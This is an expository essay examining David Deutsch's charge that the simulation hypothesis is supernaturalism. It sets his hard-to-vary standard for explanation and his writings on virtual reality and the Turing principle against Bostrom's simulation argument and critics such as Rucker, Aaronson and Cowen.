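# David Deutsch's charge that the simulation hypothesis is a form of supernaturalism

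## The simulation argument and Deutsch's test of a good explanation

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we and the whole world we observe are running on a computer. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist known for his work on quantum computation, rejects it because he classes it with belief in gods. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him by email whether he ever wonders if super-intelligent aliens made our universe as a simulation. Deutsch answered, "I reject all explanations involving the supernatural, including that one."

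In his answer to Horgan, Deutsch uses "supernatural" in his own sense, to mean anything that people believe affects us but that lies beyond any possible explanation. He can therefore apply the word to aliens with a large computer, though they are not spirits and Horgan had not mentioned magic. He had already made the charge in print against what he calls the Great Simulator, the supposed computer on which all of our reality runs. To judge the charge, readers need to know the best-known case for taking simulation seriously, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, and the standard by which Deutsch tells good explanations from bad ones.

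### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes substrate-independence, the view that a mind requires the right sort of computation but that the material carrying it out does not matter. Silicon could then, in principle, support conscious experience as neurons do. Bostrom needs only the modest claim that a computer that copied the workings of a human brain in fine detail, for instance down to the individual synapse, would have experiences. He does not claim that substrate-independence is a necessary truth, or that any program that behaves like a person would be conscious. He takes the modest claim as given, while granting that some philosophers dispute it.

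Bostrom then considers the computing power of a "posthuman" civilisation, meaning one that has acquired most of the technology that we can already show to be consistent with physical law and with limits on materials and energy. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Estimates for a single human brain range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Bostrom puts the entire mental history of humankind at between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A single planetary computer could simulate that whole history in one second with about a millionth of its capacity. Bostrom calls such a simulation an ancestor-simulation.

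Simulating the physical surroundings adds little to the computing power required, because the program has to supply only as much detail as the simulated people can check. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, represent distant stars roughly, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when somebody looks. If a simulated physicist noticed a mistake, the operators could edit the physicist's brain or go back a few seconds and run the episode again. Bostrom's description therefore easily allows for a simulation whose inhabitants could never find evidence of the hardware.

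The core of the argument is a head count. Bostrom uses four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to reach the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that have an interest in running ancestor-simulations and the resources to do it.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that such an interested civilisation runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

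They stand in this relation:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The product f_P × f_I × N_I is the average number of simulated histories for every unsimulated one, and the 1 in the denominator represents the unsimulated history. Bostrom's first version of the formula also includes the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. That term multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

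Suppose that 1% of civilisations reach the needed technology, that 1% of those run ancestor-simulations, and that each of these runs a million. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99. Two filters that each remove 99% of the candidates still leave almost everyone inside a simulation. The result reverses only when one of the fractions becomes small enough to cancel the large number:

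| f_P | f_I | N_I | Simulated histories per real one | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 trillion | 100 | 0.99 |

The last row shows why Bostrom spends so much effort on hardware. How small is "small enough" depends on N_I, and if a single planet-sized machine can run an ancestor-simulation in a fraction of a second, N_I could be vast. He concludes that at least one of three propositions must be true:

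1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage (f_P is close to 0).
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations have an interest in running ancestor-simulations (f_I is close to 0).
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations (f_sim is close to 1).

This three-way conclusion is the simulation argument. Neither of the first two options is easy to accept. The first means that nearly every civilisation fails to become posthuman, though not that extinction is near, since a species might stay at roughly our level for a very long time before dying out. The second requires civilisations that have never met to agree to a remarkable degree. Unless posthumans everywhere lose the desire to create simulated people, a shared moral objection would not be enough, because each civilisation would also have to stop its wealthy eccentrics from doing it.

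### From a fraction to a belief

The formula gives the fraction of observers who are simulated, and Bostrom uses an indifference principle to get from that fraction to what any one person should believe. The principle says that, without other evidence, a person's credence (degree of belief) in being simulated should equal the fraction of observers like them who are. In the worked example, a person should be about 99% confident of living in a simulation. Bostrom supports the principle with a comparison from genetics. Suppose that some percentage of the population carries a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, and that the sequence has no outward effect. Someone who has never had a DNA test should have that same percentage of confidence in being a carrier, even though carriers and non-carriers lead different lives and think different thoughts. Bostrom also argues that if nearly everyone is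 in a simulation and everyone bets that they are, nearly everyone wins.

Despite its general name, the principle covers ignorance about which observer one is, but not about which of several theories is true. Bostrom needs this restriction because rules that spread belief evenly over every open possibility give contradictory results when the possibilities can be divided up in more than one way.

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki 2011) identified and repaired a gap in the arithmetic. The population term cancels only if civilisations that go on to run simulations have about as many people beforehand as civilisations that never do. For example, one of two civilisations might die out after a quadrillion people have lived in it, while the other becomes posthuman after 100 billion people and runs 100 simulations of its past. The formula would put 98% of people in simulations,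 but a direct count gives about 1%. With suitable numbers, all three propositions could be false at once.

One of the two repairs assumes that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and a limit of a million is enough. If simulating civilisations typically have 100 billion people in their earlier phase, civilisations that don't run simulations would have to average more than 100 million billion for the argument to fail. With a steady 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take some 100 million years. The other repair counts only people at our own point in history, for example those with a given place in the order of births around the time of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history that gets that far has exactly one person in each place, so its total population no longer matters. Both repairs rest on mild assumptions and preserve the argument's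 three-way conclusion.

Readers often credit Bostrom with the third proposition alone, and he has corrected them more than once. He ended the 2003 paper by advising readers to divide their credence roughly evenly among the three. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that he believes we are probably not simulated. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, traces a figure of about 20% to one of Bostrom's 2005 papers. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gave the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declined to name a number, partly because it would look more precise than the evidence allows. He also pointed out that a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. But if the argument is sound, nobody can consistently expect our descendants to run great numbers of ancestor-simulations and also feel sure of not being in one.

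### Why Deutsch wants more than testability

Deutsch's standard grew out of the work of the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled wondering in 1919 how Einstein's theory of gravitation differed from the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. An Adlerian can attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, which in the first case made the man need to prove that he dared commit a crime. A Freudian can attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory could not explain. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars close to the Sun would appear slightly displaced, and photographs from the 1919 eclipse could have shown that they did not. Popper concluded that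 a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, a criterion known as falsifiability.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) accepts that scientific theories must be testable but denies that testability made science succeed, since people have always made testable claims. A prophet who says the Sun will go out next Tuesday makes one, as does a gambler who predicts a win tonight. When the prophecy fails, the prophet picks another date and has learned nothing. Deutsch thinks such people lack an explanation, an account of what is really there, how it behaves and why. Someone who has often watched a conjurer saw people in half can correctly predict every time that the victim will reappear unharmed, without knowing how the trick works.

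Explanations are common too, and most are worthless. Deutsch's main example is the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother, Demeter, negotiates her release on terms that include a marriage and a magic seed that compels Persephone to go back once a year. While Persephone is away, Demeter's grief makes the world cold. The myth explains winter, and it is testable. If Demeter's sadness caused winter, winter would come everywhere at once, but Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

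Deutsch argues that the myth was defective even before evidence from the southern hemisphere refuted it. He makes up a rival in which Persephone escapes and returns each spring to take revenge by cooling the underworld with spring air, which drives its hot air up to us as summer. This version fits the same observations but asserts nearly the opposite. The Norse attributed the weather to the fortunes of Freyr, a god of spring, in a war against cold and darkness. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm during their winter, they could have said that Demeter banishes warmth from her vicinity and that it collects in the southern hemisphere. Deutsch calls such myths bad explanations because details like the marriage, the seed and the choice of gods have no connection with anything we know about winter, so a storyteller can replace them and still account for the seasons.

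The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to the plane of its orbit. For half the year the northern hemisphere tilts towards the Sun and receives more heat per square metre, and for the other half the southern hemisphere does. The explanation needs each of its details, and we can check them without observing the seasons. For example, surfaces angled away from a source of heat warm up less, and the axis of a spinning sphere in space keeps pointing the same way. The same tilt also explains why the Sun's height in the sky changes over the year. Replacing the Sun with the Moon would make the explanation fail. If the two hemispheres had turned out to have the same seasons at the same time, its defenders "would have had nowhere to go". Deutsch calls an explanation like this "hard to vary", and he considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still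 accounting for what it is supposed to account for.

A good explanation is also hard to limit to particular places. Deutsch imagines an ancient astronomer who has worked out that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons but dislikes the implication that distant lands have opposite seasons. The astronomer could claim that the theory gives the right dates for the known world and that everywhere else has the same seasons at the same time. The amended theory would fit all the available evidence, but the tilt could no longer be the cause of the seasons anywhere, even on the astronomer's home island.

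### What this adds to Popper

Popper objected to rescuing a refuted theory with an ad hoc change. Deutsch applies the objection before any experiment, because one can already see how easily a theory could be changed in this way. He holds that scientists reject the overwhelming majority of false theories on that ground alone, without testing them. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), Deutsch presents his position as close to Popper's, differing "if at all" in treating fundamental science as exclusively explanatory. He says an explanation is bad if it seems not to account for the thing in question, seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or could easily be adapted to account for anything.

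Deutsch also sets a stricter standard for refutation. A conflicting result only makes a theory problematic, and the theory is refuted when a good rival explains both the old facts and the new one. When neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, physicists had no such rival to relativity, and a badly attached optical cable turned out to explain the result.

Two remarks in the 2011 book bear on the reply to Horgan. Deutsch says that denying that some regularity in nature has an explanation amounts to believing in the supernatural, like insisting that a conjuring trick is actual magic. He also says we should conclude that a thing is real if and only if it figures in our best explanation of something. By that rule, the mere possibility of a simulating computer gives us no reason to conclude that one exists, because it would have to explain something we observe.

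A weakness of the standard is that *hard to vary* has no unit of measurement, and the 2015 paper gives no precise criteria for it. *The Worldview of David Deutsch*, on the web forum LessWrong, includes the criticism that the test is a rather subjective form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, and leaves open why simplicity should be a sign of truth. Deutsch rejects the comparison with Occam because "Demeter did it" is about as simple as an explanation can be, yet is still easy to vary. This answers the first part of the criticism, but he concedes much of the second.

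In chapter 7 of his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch writes that truth and explanatory power have no logically necessary connection, and that "a bad explanation (such as solipsism) may be true", solipsism being the view that only one's own mind exists. The chapter is a dialogue on the Eiffel Tower. Deutsch's opponent proposes that gravity works as physicists believe, except that Deutsch will float if he jumps. Every past observation agrees with this, so no evidence refutes it. Deutsch rejects it because the exception solves no problem and spoils the existing explanation of gravity. If gravity is the curvature of spacetime, the exception leaves unexplained what would hold him up and whether it would also hold up his clothes. He deals more briefly with theories that add unobservable entities, such as particles that never interact with other matter, and considers their failure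 to solve any problem reason enough to drop them.

None of this proves that David would fall, and Deutsch does not claim that it does. In his 2015 paper, he distinguishes whether an explanation is true from how good it is. Its truth depends on the facts and never changes, while its quality depends on what else people know at the time, so a good explanation can be further from the truth than a bad one. If the simulation hypothesis is a bad explanation, Deutsch has a reason to leave it out of his picture of the world, but he has not shown that it is false. Bostrom would then ask how probable the hypothesis is, a question Deutsch rejects because his account of scientific method excludes credences.

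## Virtual reality in The Fabric of Reality, 1997

Deutsch worked out his view of simulated worlds six years before Bostrom's paper, in chapters 4 to 6 of *The Fabric of Reality*. He wanted to know how people can understand the universe when they have no direct contact with anything outside their minds. Virtual reality interested him because it seems to show how easily the senses could mislead us.

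### The planetarium and Dr Johnson's rock

Chapter 4 starts from Galileo's dispute with the Inquisition. The Church was willing to let astronomers use the heliocentric theory, in which the Earth goes round the Sun, to make predictions, but it denied that Galileo could know the theory was true, because God could have produced the same observations in infinitely many ways. Deutsch reconstructs the view that the Inquisition made Galileo endorse, in which the Earth stands still and the planets follow complicated looping paths that look, from Earth, exactly as they would if the Earth and the planets all went round the Sun.

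Deutsch adds a modern version, in which the Earth sits inside a giant planetarium that displays a solar system. Outside the planetarium there could be anything, or nothing. To match present-day astronomy, it would have to redirect our radar pulses, capture our space probes, and send our astronauts home with suitable moon rocks and altered memories. Deutsch grants that no experiment could rule this out. He also refuses to dismiss it as absurd, because most people in Galileo's time thought it absurd that the Earth moves.

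Deutsch objects that both theories are bad explanations. If someone asks why a planet moves backwards across the sky in a particular loop, the Inquisition can only answer that it would look that way if the heliocentric theory were true. People therefore have to understand the heliocentric theory before they can use the Inquisition's, which adds only a complication that nobody can explain. Believers in the planetarium have to explain the solar system it displays, which astronomers were already trying to explain, and also how the planetarium works.

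Deutsch treats the Inquisition's theory as a variant of solipsism, because both assume an arbitrary boundary that human reason cannot reach past. Solipsists draw it around a single mind, the Inquisition drew it around the Earth, and some creationists draw it in time, at a creation six thousand years ago that included misleading evidence of earlier events. Deutsch's later charge of supernaturalism comes from this argument. He objects to the boundary itself, whether people place a god or a computer beyond it.

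Deutsch bases his test of what is real on an anecdote about the eighteenth-century writer Samuel Johnson. Johnson's biographer, James Boswell, remarked that nobody could refute Bishop Berkeley's theory that the material world does not exist. Johnson responded by kicking a large rock so that his foot bounced back, and said, "I refute it thus." Deutsch derives the rule that if something can kick back, it exists, where kicking back means affecting us in ways that need an explanation of their own. Galileo could not touch the planets, but he could explain the patterns in their light only by supposing that real planets moved round the Sun.

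In Deutsch's fuller version, an entity is real if, according to the simplest explanation, it is complex and autonomous, meaning it behaves independently of us. Reflections in a mirror are complex but not autonomous. All their complexity comes from the objects in front of the mirror, so we do not believe there are people behind it.

Deutsch also states the rule in terms of computation, saying that a thing is real if it would take a substantial amount of computation to give us the illusion that it is. If Johnson's leg rebounded every time he stretched it out, a very short program could produce that sensation. To reproduce his experience with a rock, a program would have to keep track of where the rock is, how heavy and hard it is, how firmly the ground holds it, and whether somebody else has just kicked it away. Any such program has to contain a full account of the rock. A solipsist can call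 it a dream-rock, but must otherwise give the same account as everyone else.

The rule also allows belief in things that nobody has seen. Deutsch imagines feeling a sudden pain in his shoulder on a busy street. The pain could have many causes, but if he then saw an air-gun pellet rolling away on the pavement, he would infer that a hidden prankster had shot him, though he might never see the prankster and no experiment could rule one out.

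### Inside a flight simulator

In chapter 5, Deutsch defines virtual reality as any situation in which a machine gives a person the experience of being in a specified environment. A flight simulator is a simple virtual-reality generator. Any such machine needs sensors to detect what the user does, devices to produce sensations, and a computer to work out how the environment responds. Deutsch expects engineers will eventually connect the computer directly to the user's nerves, so that the user lies motionless while seeming to live in another world. After that, the only task would be to write programs for different environments.

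Deutsch's definition of virtual reality covers only experiences of things outside the mind. A generator can make a thunderstorm appear in front of a pilot but cannot determine what the pilot thinks about it. To do that, it would have to override the pilot's mind, which Deutsch says would amount to replacing the pilot with a different person. Deutsch's user has a biological brain outside the program, whereas the people in Bostrom's simulations are part of the program, and the operators can edit their brains.

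Johnson could have performed his test in a flight simulator, where he would open the throttle, hear engines roar and feel their thrust, although there were no engines. Deutsch thinks the test would still give the right answer, because Johnson would be feeling the effects of a computer that calculates what an engine would do. The calculation is a physical process in an ordinary object outside Johnson's mind, and it responds in a complex and autonomous way. Johnson would be right that something real had kicked back but wrong about what it was, as he would have been if his rock had turned out to be a camouflaged animal.

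Johnson can conclude from Deutsch's computational rule that something complex exists outside him, but he needs further explanations to find out what it is. Taken literally, the rule would make the simulated engine real too, since producing the illusion of an engine takes a lot of computation, but the flight-simulator example shows that Deutsch does not intend this.

A rendering (Deutsch's word for the environment that a generator produces) is accurate if it would respond as intended to everything the user might do. Deutsch gives the example of a tennis match on a simulated Centre Court at Wimbledon. If the player can move in just two perceptibly different ways each second, there are 2ⁿ possible games after *n* seconds, and after about four minutes they outnumber the atoms in the universe, so no player can try them all. A single difference from the real court would show that the copy is inaccurate,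 but someone who knows the real court perfectly and finds no difference after hours of play still can't certify that the copy is accurate. It might have responded wrongly to something the player didn't try. In Deutsch's example, a nuclear submarine might have come up through the grass if the player had sat in the umpire's chair and shouted "fault!"

Experiments can likewise show a scientific theory to be false but never to be true. Deutsch considers the similarity more than an analogy, because to render a physically possible environment accurately, a programmer needs rules that predict the outcome of every experiment anyone could perform there, and finding those rules means understanding the environment's physics. He also holds that all our experience of the outside world is already virtual reality, which our brains produce from nerve signals and from theories that we were born with or have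 learned. It follows that nobody could certify that they live in base reality, the unsimulated world. Deutsch can accept this because he thinks nobody can certify any other scientific belief either.

### The Turing principle

In Chapter 6, Deutsch asks which environments a virtual-reality generator could render if engineers had unlimited time and memory. A slow computer would not limit which environments it could render, because the machine could stop the user's brain while it finished a calculation. The user would notice nothing, but might come out after what felt like five minutes and find that years had passed.

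Logic does limit what the machine can render, as Deutsch proves with a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Every program the machine can run, and so every environment it can render, can be put on a numbered list. But there are environments that differ from the first on the list during the first minute, from the second during the second minute, and so on for ever. Such an environment can't be on the list, so the machine can't render it. Environments of this kind vastly outnumber those that any machine can render.

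In 1936, Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post independently designed abstract computers, and mathematicians soon proved that all three could perform exactly the same computations. Turing's machine reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. He proved that one machine of this type, given the right program, could perform any computation that any other could, a result known as the universality of computation.

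Turing's idea was about what mathematicians can calculate. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned it into a claim about nature: a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Turing's machine could not do this in a world of classical physics, where quantities vary continuously, so there are more possible states than the machine has possible inputs. Deutsch described a quantum computer that, as far as anyone knew, could do it in the world quantum theory describes.

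In the 1997 book, Deutsch extended the claim to virtual reality. The strongest form of what he calls the Turing principle is that one can build a virtual-reality generator that can render every physically possible environment. Its builders would need to design it only once, but would have to keep supplying it with memory, energy and maintenance.

Deutsch thinks the Turing principle explains why we can understand the world. To understand a law of nature, a physical object such as a brain has to contain a representation of it. If no physical object could represent how the rest of nature behaves, some of nature would be incomprehensible to every possible scientist. According to the principle, a single object could imitate all of nature. Deutsch concludes that the laws of physics "mandate their own comprehensibility". He also believes that whatever is physically possible happens in some universe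 of a multiverse, so he infers that beings who understand the laws arbitrarily well exist somewhere.

The argument is weakest in its step from imitation to understanding. A machine may be able to run the right program even if nobody ever discovers the program or can explain why it works. Deutsch recognises that understanding also requires that the knowledge be physically possible to create, and that the machine be able to represent the laws themselves as well as their predictions. He says that the laws of physics meet these requirements, but the possibility of a universal generator does not guarantee that they do.

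No one has derived the principle from the whole of known physics, either. In the 1985 paper, Deutsch compared it with the conservation of energy, which scientists can test only through other theories. Nobody could check infinitely many programs to show that none of them simulates a particular system, but a well-tested theory that contradicted the principle would refute it indirectly. In *Interesting problems* (2004), the physicist Michael Nielsen said that, as far as he knew, it was still an open question whether the principle holds in general relativity or in the standard model of particle physics. He thought it appealed to physicists partly because they would like the world to be comprehensible. In chapter 14, Deutsch defends the principle by arguing that no rival theory explains as much. The theory that the world is only half comprehensible, for example, would explain nothing unless it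 also explained why the fraction was a half.

If the Turing principle is true, a computer could render a world like ours, so Deutsch cannot object to the simulation hypothesis by arguing that such a machine is impossible. He even defended a cosmology that would allow enormous simulations. The physicist Frank Tipler had proposed that the universe will collapse towards an "omega point" in a way that lets computers complete infinitely many steps before the end. In chapter 14, Deutsch accepted this as the best available physics, because the Turing principle seemed to require unlimited computation. He did not endorse Tipler's theology, which identified the society of that distant future with God, and he regarded Tipler's forecast that this society would resurrect the dead in virtual reality as speculation. By 2011, he thought observations had refuted the cosmology. Tipler still defends both the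 cosmology and the theology. When Horgan asked him in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024) whether we are living in a simulation, Tipler replied "Of course" and identified the programmer with the cosmological singularity.

### Prisoners on a chessboard

Towards the end of chapter 6, Deutsch asks what would follow if we had been studying the program of a cosmic planetarium all along. He answers, "So what?" We would have been studying a smaller part of reality than we thought, as astronomers had before they knew of other galaxies. He concedes that our part of reality could logically be untypical of some larger structure that we cannot reach or understand, but he considers it irrational to build on that possibility. He would entertain such theories when, and only when, they explain things better than simpler rivals do. This position is milder than his later reply to Horgan because it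 allows for evidence that would make a planetarium part of physics.

Deutsch then imagines people who have spent their lives inside a universal virtual-reality generator that runs on the wrong laws of physics. He thinks these prisoners could learn about the world outside as well as the program that runs their prison, provided that they look for explanations and not only for predictions. They will want to know where they and the things around them came from. In most virtual environments, they could not answer those questions from anything inside, because somebody outside designed the objects.

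Deutsch's example is a virtual-reality game of chess in which the player takes the part of the king and has no memory of any other life. The player discovers the laws of this world by the usual methods of science, learning for instance that checkmate and stalemate are possible and that no position can have nine white pawns. Once the player understands the laws well enough, it becomes clear that a few pieces on 64 squares are far too simple to have thoughts. Since the player is thinking, the laws of chess can't be the only laws that govern the player's mind.

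The player can also ask whether a mind could have developed on the board over many earlier games. However long play continues, the pieces never form a pattern that reproduces itself, so life can't evolve, and without life neither can intelligence. The player concludes that his or her mind must have originated somewhere else, in a wider world with different laws. The player can also infer, for example, that those laws must allow objects complex enough to think.

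Deutsch points out that this is anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact of one's own existence. It usually needs extra assumptions, and here the player has to know roughly how complex a thinking thing must be. Deutsch therefore adds a different kind of clue, the odd exceptions in the rules of chess, such as castling, in which the king and a rook move in the same turn. These exceptions complicate the rules but improve the game. A thoughtful player could treat them as "fossil evidence" that the rules had once been different and had a history outside the board.

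A prisoner who had never seen a designed object might not think to ask whether the rules make a good game. Deutsch believes that people reach explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, so inexperience would not make the discovery impossible. But he doesn't claim that it is certain. The prisoners might give up and wrongly conclude that there was nothing more to explain.

Jailers who hold people in a virtual-reality prison must do more than stop them from seeing out, because trying to explain any feature of the prison might lead the prisoners to the outside world. The longer the illusion has to last, the more ingenious the program must be. To maintain it forever, the jailers would have to make the environment "self-contained as regards explanations", so that explaining what happens inside never required anything outside. Deutsch doubts that any part of reality short of the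 whole has this property. If he is right, an undetectable simulation would be very hard to build, even if the program never made a visible mistake.

Deutsch raises this as a doubt but does not prove it. The chess world is also an easy case for his argument, because its laws obviously do not allow for minds. In one of Bostrom's ancestor-simulations, the simulated brains would do the thinking, and the inhabitants would find a long evolutionary record that explained where their brains came from. They would therefore lack the chess player's first clue and would have to rely on something like castling, a feature of their world that nothing inside it could explain.

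Even then, the inhabitants would have no immediate reason to believe that a computer was simulating their world. Deutsch writes that when something seems incomprehensible, scientists treat it only as evidence of something they do not yet understand, which could be a conjuring trick, an advanced technology or a new law of physics. By his rule, the inhabitants should conclude that they live in a simulation only if that explained the strange feature better than a new law of physics would.

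## The charge in print and in interviews, 2002 to 2021

In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch showed little concern at the thought that we might live in a cosmic planetarium. Five years later, in *It from Qubit*, Deutsch (2002) called a similar idea a chimera, the idea that everything we think of as reality is a program on a gigantic computer, which he named the Great Simulator. The manuscript, published in 2004, is dated September 2002, the year before Bostrom's paper came out, and does not cite Bostrom. Deutsch was arguing with people who hoped to base physics on computation, and he treated the Great Simulator as a failed explanation of the laws of physics.

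### Why anyone would want a Great Simulator

The physicist John Wheeler had asked whether information plays a basic role in physics, a question he called "It from Bit?" Deutsch prefers to start from the qubit, the simplest quantum system. Measuring a qubit gives one of two results, like reading a bit, but the qubit itself changes continuously. Almost any operation on a pair of qubits, repeated in the right pattern, can carry out every possible quantum computation. A computer that works this way could imitate any physical system, down to the local events that produce its behaviour.

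Physics and computation therefore fit together remarkably well, and the Great Simulator seems to explain why. If the laws of physics are computer programs, it is no surprise that we can write them as programs. The computers we build would be further examples of one computer imitating another. Physical effects would pass from each place to its neighbours because complex computations consist of simple steps. The Great Simulator might be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes according to the states of the cells around it.

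Deutsch replies that this "entails giving up on explanation in science". Because computation is universal, a program behaves the same on any suitable computer, so its behaviour does not reveal the hardware. If we were software, all our experiments would be part of the program's behaviour, and we could never learn the real physics, which would be the physics of the Great Simulator's hardware.

Deutsch's essay takes an example of how little simulated people could notice from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. In the novel, a company runs uploaded human minds in a virtual world. To save money, it uses an optimising program to replace pieces of code with faster ones that have the same effect. The simulated people cannot perceive the changes. Eventually the program deletes the people and their whole world because the simulation generates no output.

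Deutsch points out that the same independence from hardware limits what the theory of computation can explain about real physics. Steam engines are possible and perpetual motion machines are not, but the theory cannot explain the difference, because a computer that can simulate a process can also simulate it running backwards. Likewise, simulated people who understood computation perfectly could not deduce which machines were possible in base reality.

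He admits that nobody can prove we are not software. "Like all conspiracy theories, this one is untestable," he writes, adding that anyone willing to believe such theories might as well go back to explaining the world by "the sex lives of Greek gods".

Deutsch's conclusion is stronger than universality alone can support. Universality means that many kinds of hardware could produce the same observations. But he holds that observations never single out one theory, and that scientists choose between theories by comparing explanations. To show that simulated people cannot understand the hardware, he also has to assume that everything in their world can be explained without the hardware or its builders. That might not be true if the program made rounding errors.

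### Computers inside the universe

Deutsch raised a different objection in *What is Computation?*, a 2008 conference talk at Indiana University. He began with the fact that the laws of physics involve only computable functions, although almost all mathematical functions are uncomputable, and he agreed that this needs an explanation. Religious people attribute it to God, he said, while some programmers imagine "a great computer in the sky" that runs us all as simulations, as in the film *The Matrix*.

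Deutsch thinks both groups treat computation as prior to physics. In his view, a computation is a physical process, and the laws of physics determine which functions a machine can compute. Under different laws, machines might compute functions that ours never could.

He compared the mistake with Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise, because catching up would take infinitely many steps. Zeno assumed that a mathematical notion of infinity determined what a runner could do, when only the laws of physics determine that. Deutsch concluded that we must think of computers as "inside the universe, subject to its laws", not as machines that existed first and generated the laws.

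If Deutsch is right, the Great Simulator cannot explain why our physics is computable. It would be a physical machine in its own world, and the fact that that world's laws allowed universal computers would also need explaining. This removes one reason for believing in the Great Simulator, but it does not rule out a machine that obeys the laws of base reality and runs our world.

Some people who base physics on computation had never believed in such a machine. Deutsch emailed the mathematician and science-fiction writer Rudy Rucker to recommend the essay, and Rucker responded in 2005 in *Feedburner. "It From Bit" or "It From Qubit"?* Rucker holds that every process, including ripples on water, is a computation, but he called the Great Simulator a straw man. Even if a single computation generated the universe, he wrote, it would not have to run on anything. He described Stephen Wolfram's hope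 of finding a simple rule that rewrites a network repeatedly until it produces something like our universe. If Wolfram found it, the rewriting would be the bottom level of reality.

A universe like this has no hidden hardware, so Deutsch's argument from universality does not apply to it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supports Rucker's point in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, arguing that the laws of physics can be computable without anybody computing them, just as spacetime can be curved without a larger flat space for it to curve in.

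Rucker therefore defends the idea of a computational universe but gives up the idea of a simulated one as readily as Deutsch does. His view also conflicts with the 2008 talk, because he treats a computation as more basic than physics. He says we can't answer why that basic computation exists, and Deutsch would be unlikely to accept that either.

### The argument Deutsch gave Tyler Cowen

In April 2021, the economist Tyler Cowen (2021) asked Deutsch on his podcast whether we are living in a simulation. Deutsch said no and gave much fuller reasons than in his one-line answer to Horgan. Together with what he had said a few minutes earlier about limits on understanding, they make this argument:

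1. Believing in a barrier beyond which nobody can understand reality is logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural.
2. If we live in a simulation that we cannot get out of, its hardware lies beyond such a barrier.
3. Neither experiment nor argument can distinguish a simulator of this kind from Zeus or Odin.
4. We should therefore reject the simulation hypothesis out of hand, as we reject Zeus.

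Deutsch equates a barrier to understanding with the supernatural because whatever lay past it would be just as if Zeus ruled there, and it would still affect us. Cowen objected that plenty of things already seem beyond him, such as the distribution of prime numbers and the market for copper. Deutsch replied that nobody understands anything fully. He denies only that there is a point past which our understanding cannot improve.

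He has since accepted some limits. In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether some interesting problems might be insoluble. Deutsch answered that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning that no proof can settle them, and that we know this because mathematicians have an argument for it. He objects to limits that people assert without explanation.

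The equivalence with the supernatural therefore holds, at most, for unexplained barriers. Deutsch himself partly explained the barrier around a simulation in 2002, when he argued from universality that hardware cannot be identified from the software running on it. He could still object that nobody has explained why there should be a simulation at all.

To show that a simulation involves such a barrier, Deutsch told Cowen that we could not tell whether the computer was made of silicon or iron, or whether it obeyed our laws of computation. He conceded that its physics must be "at least a superset of our physics", but thought we could learn very little from that.

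Even this concession may go too far. Aaronson notes that an ordinary digital computer can do anything a quantum computer can, though perhaps exponentially more slowly, so base reality might have no quantum physics. Rucker (2005), in *"It From Bit" or "It From Qubit"?*, reports Wolfram's similar suggestion that there could be a digital layer underneath quantum mechanics. Simulated people could safely infer only that the outside world allows whatever computations their own world requires, though this is still more than anyone can infer about a god such as Zeus.

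The barrier might not be permanent, either. Deutsch said that if supernatural beings took down their wall, we could cross it. Simulators could do the same by sending us a description of their hardware. Deutsch avoids this difficulty by limiting his argument to simulations we can't escape.

Deutsch asked how someone who accepts that Zeus did it should respond to someone else who says that Odin did. No experiment could distinguish either god from a perfectly sealed simulation. An argument might distinguish them, because a computer like ours could not run a world with uncomputable laws, whereas Zeus could presumably rule one. But Aaronson points out that a determined believer can suppose that the simulators have "hypercomputers", machines that solve problems no ordinary computer can. The hypothesis then no longer excludes uncomputable laws, one of the few things it had ruled out, and the simulator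 becomes as adaptable as Zeus.

The premises, if right, justify leaving the simulation hypothesis out of our explanations, but not answering Cowen's question with a flat "No", since Deutsch had admitted in 2002 that the hypothesis cannot be disproved.

Cowen noticed the gap and said he gets very suspicious when somebody rejects an empirical claim on methodological grounds. It reminded him of the argument that we must be able to perceive reality, because otherwise we could not know that we couldn't. He said this argument does not prove that we perceive reality. Philosophers call it a transcendental argument, meaning one that infers how things are from what knowledge requires.

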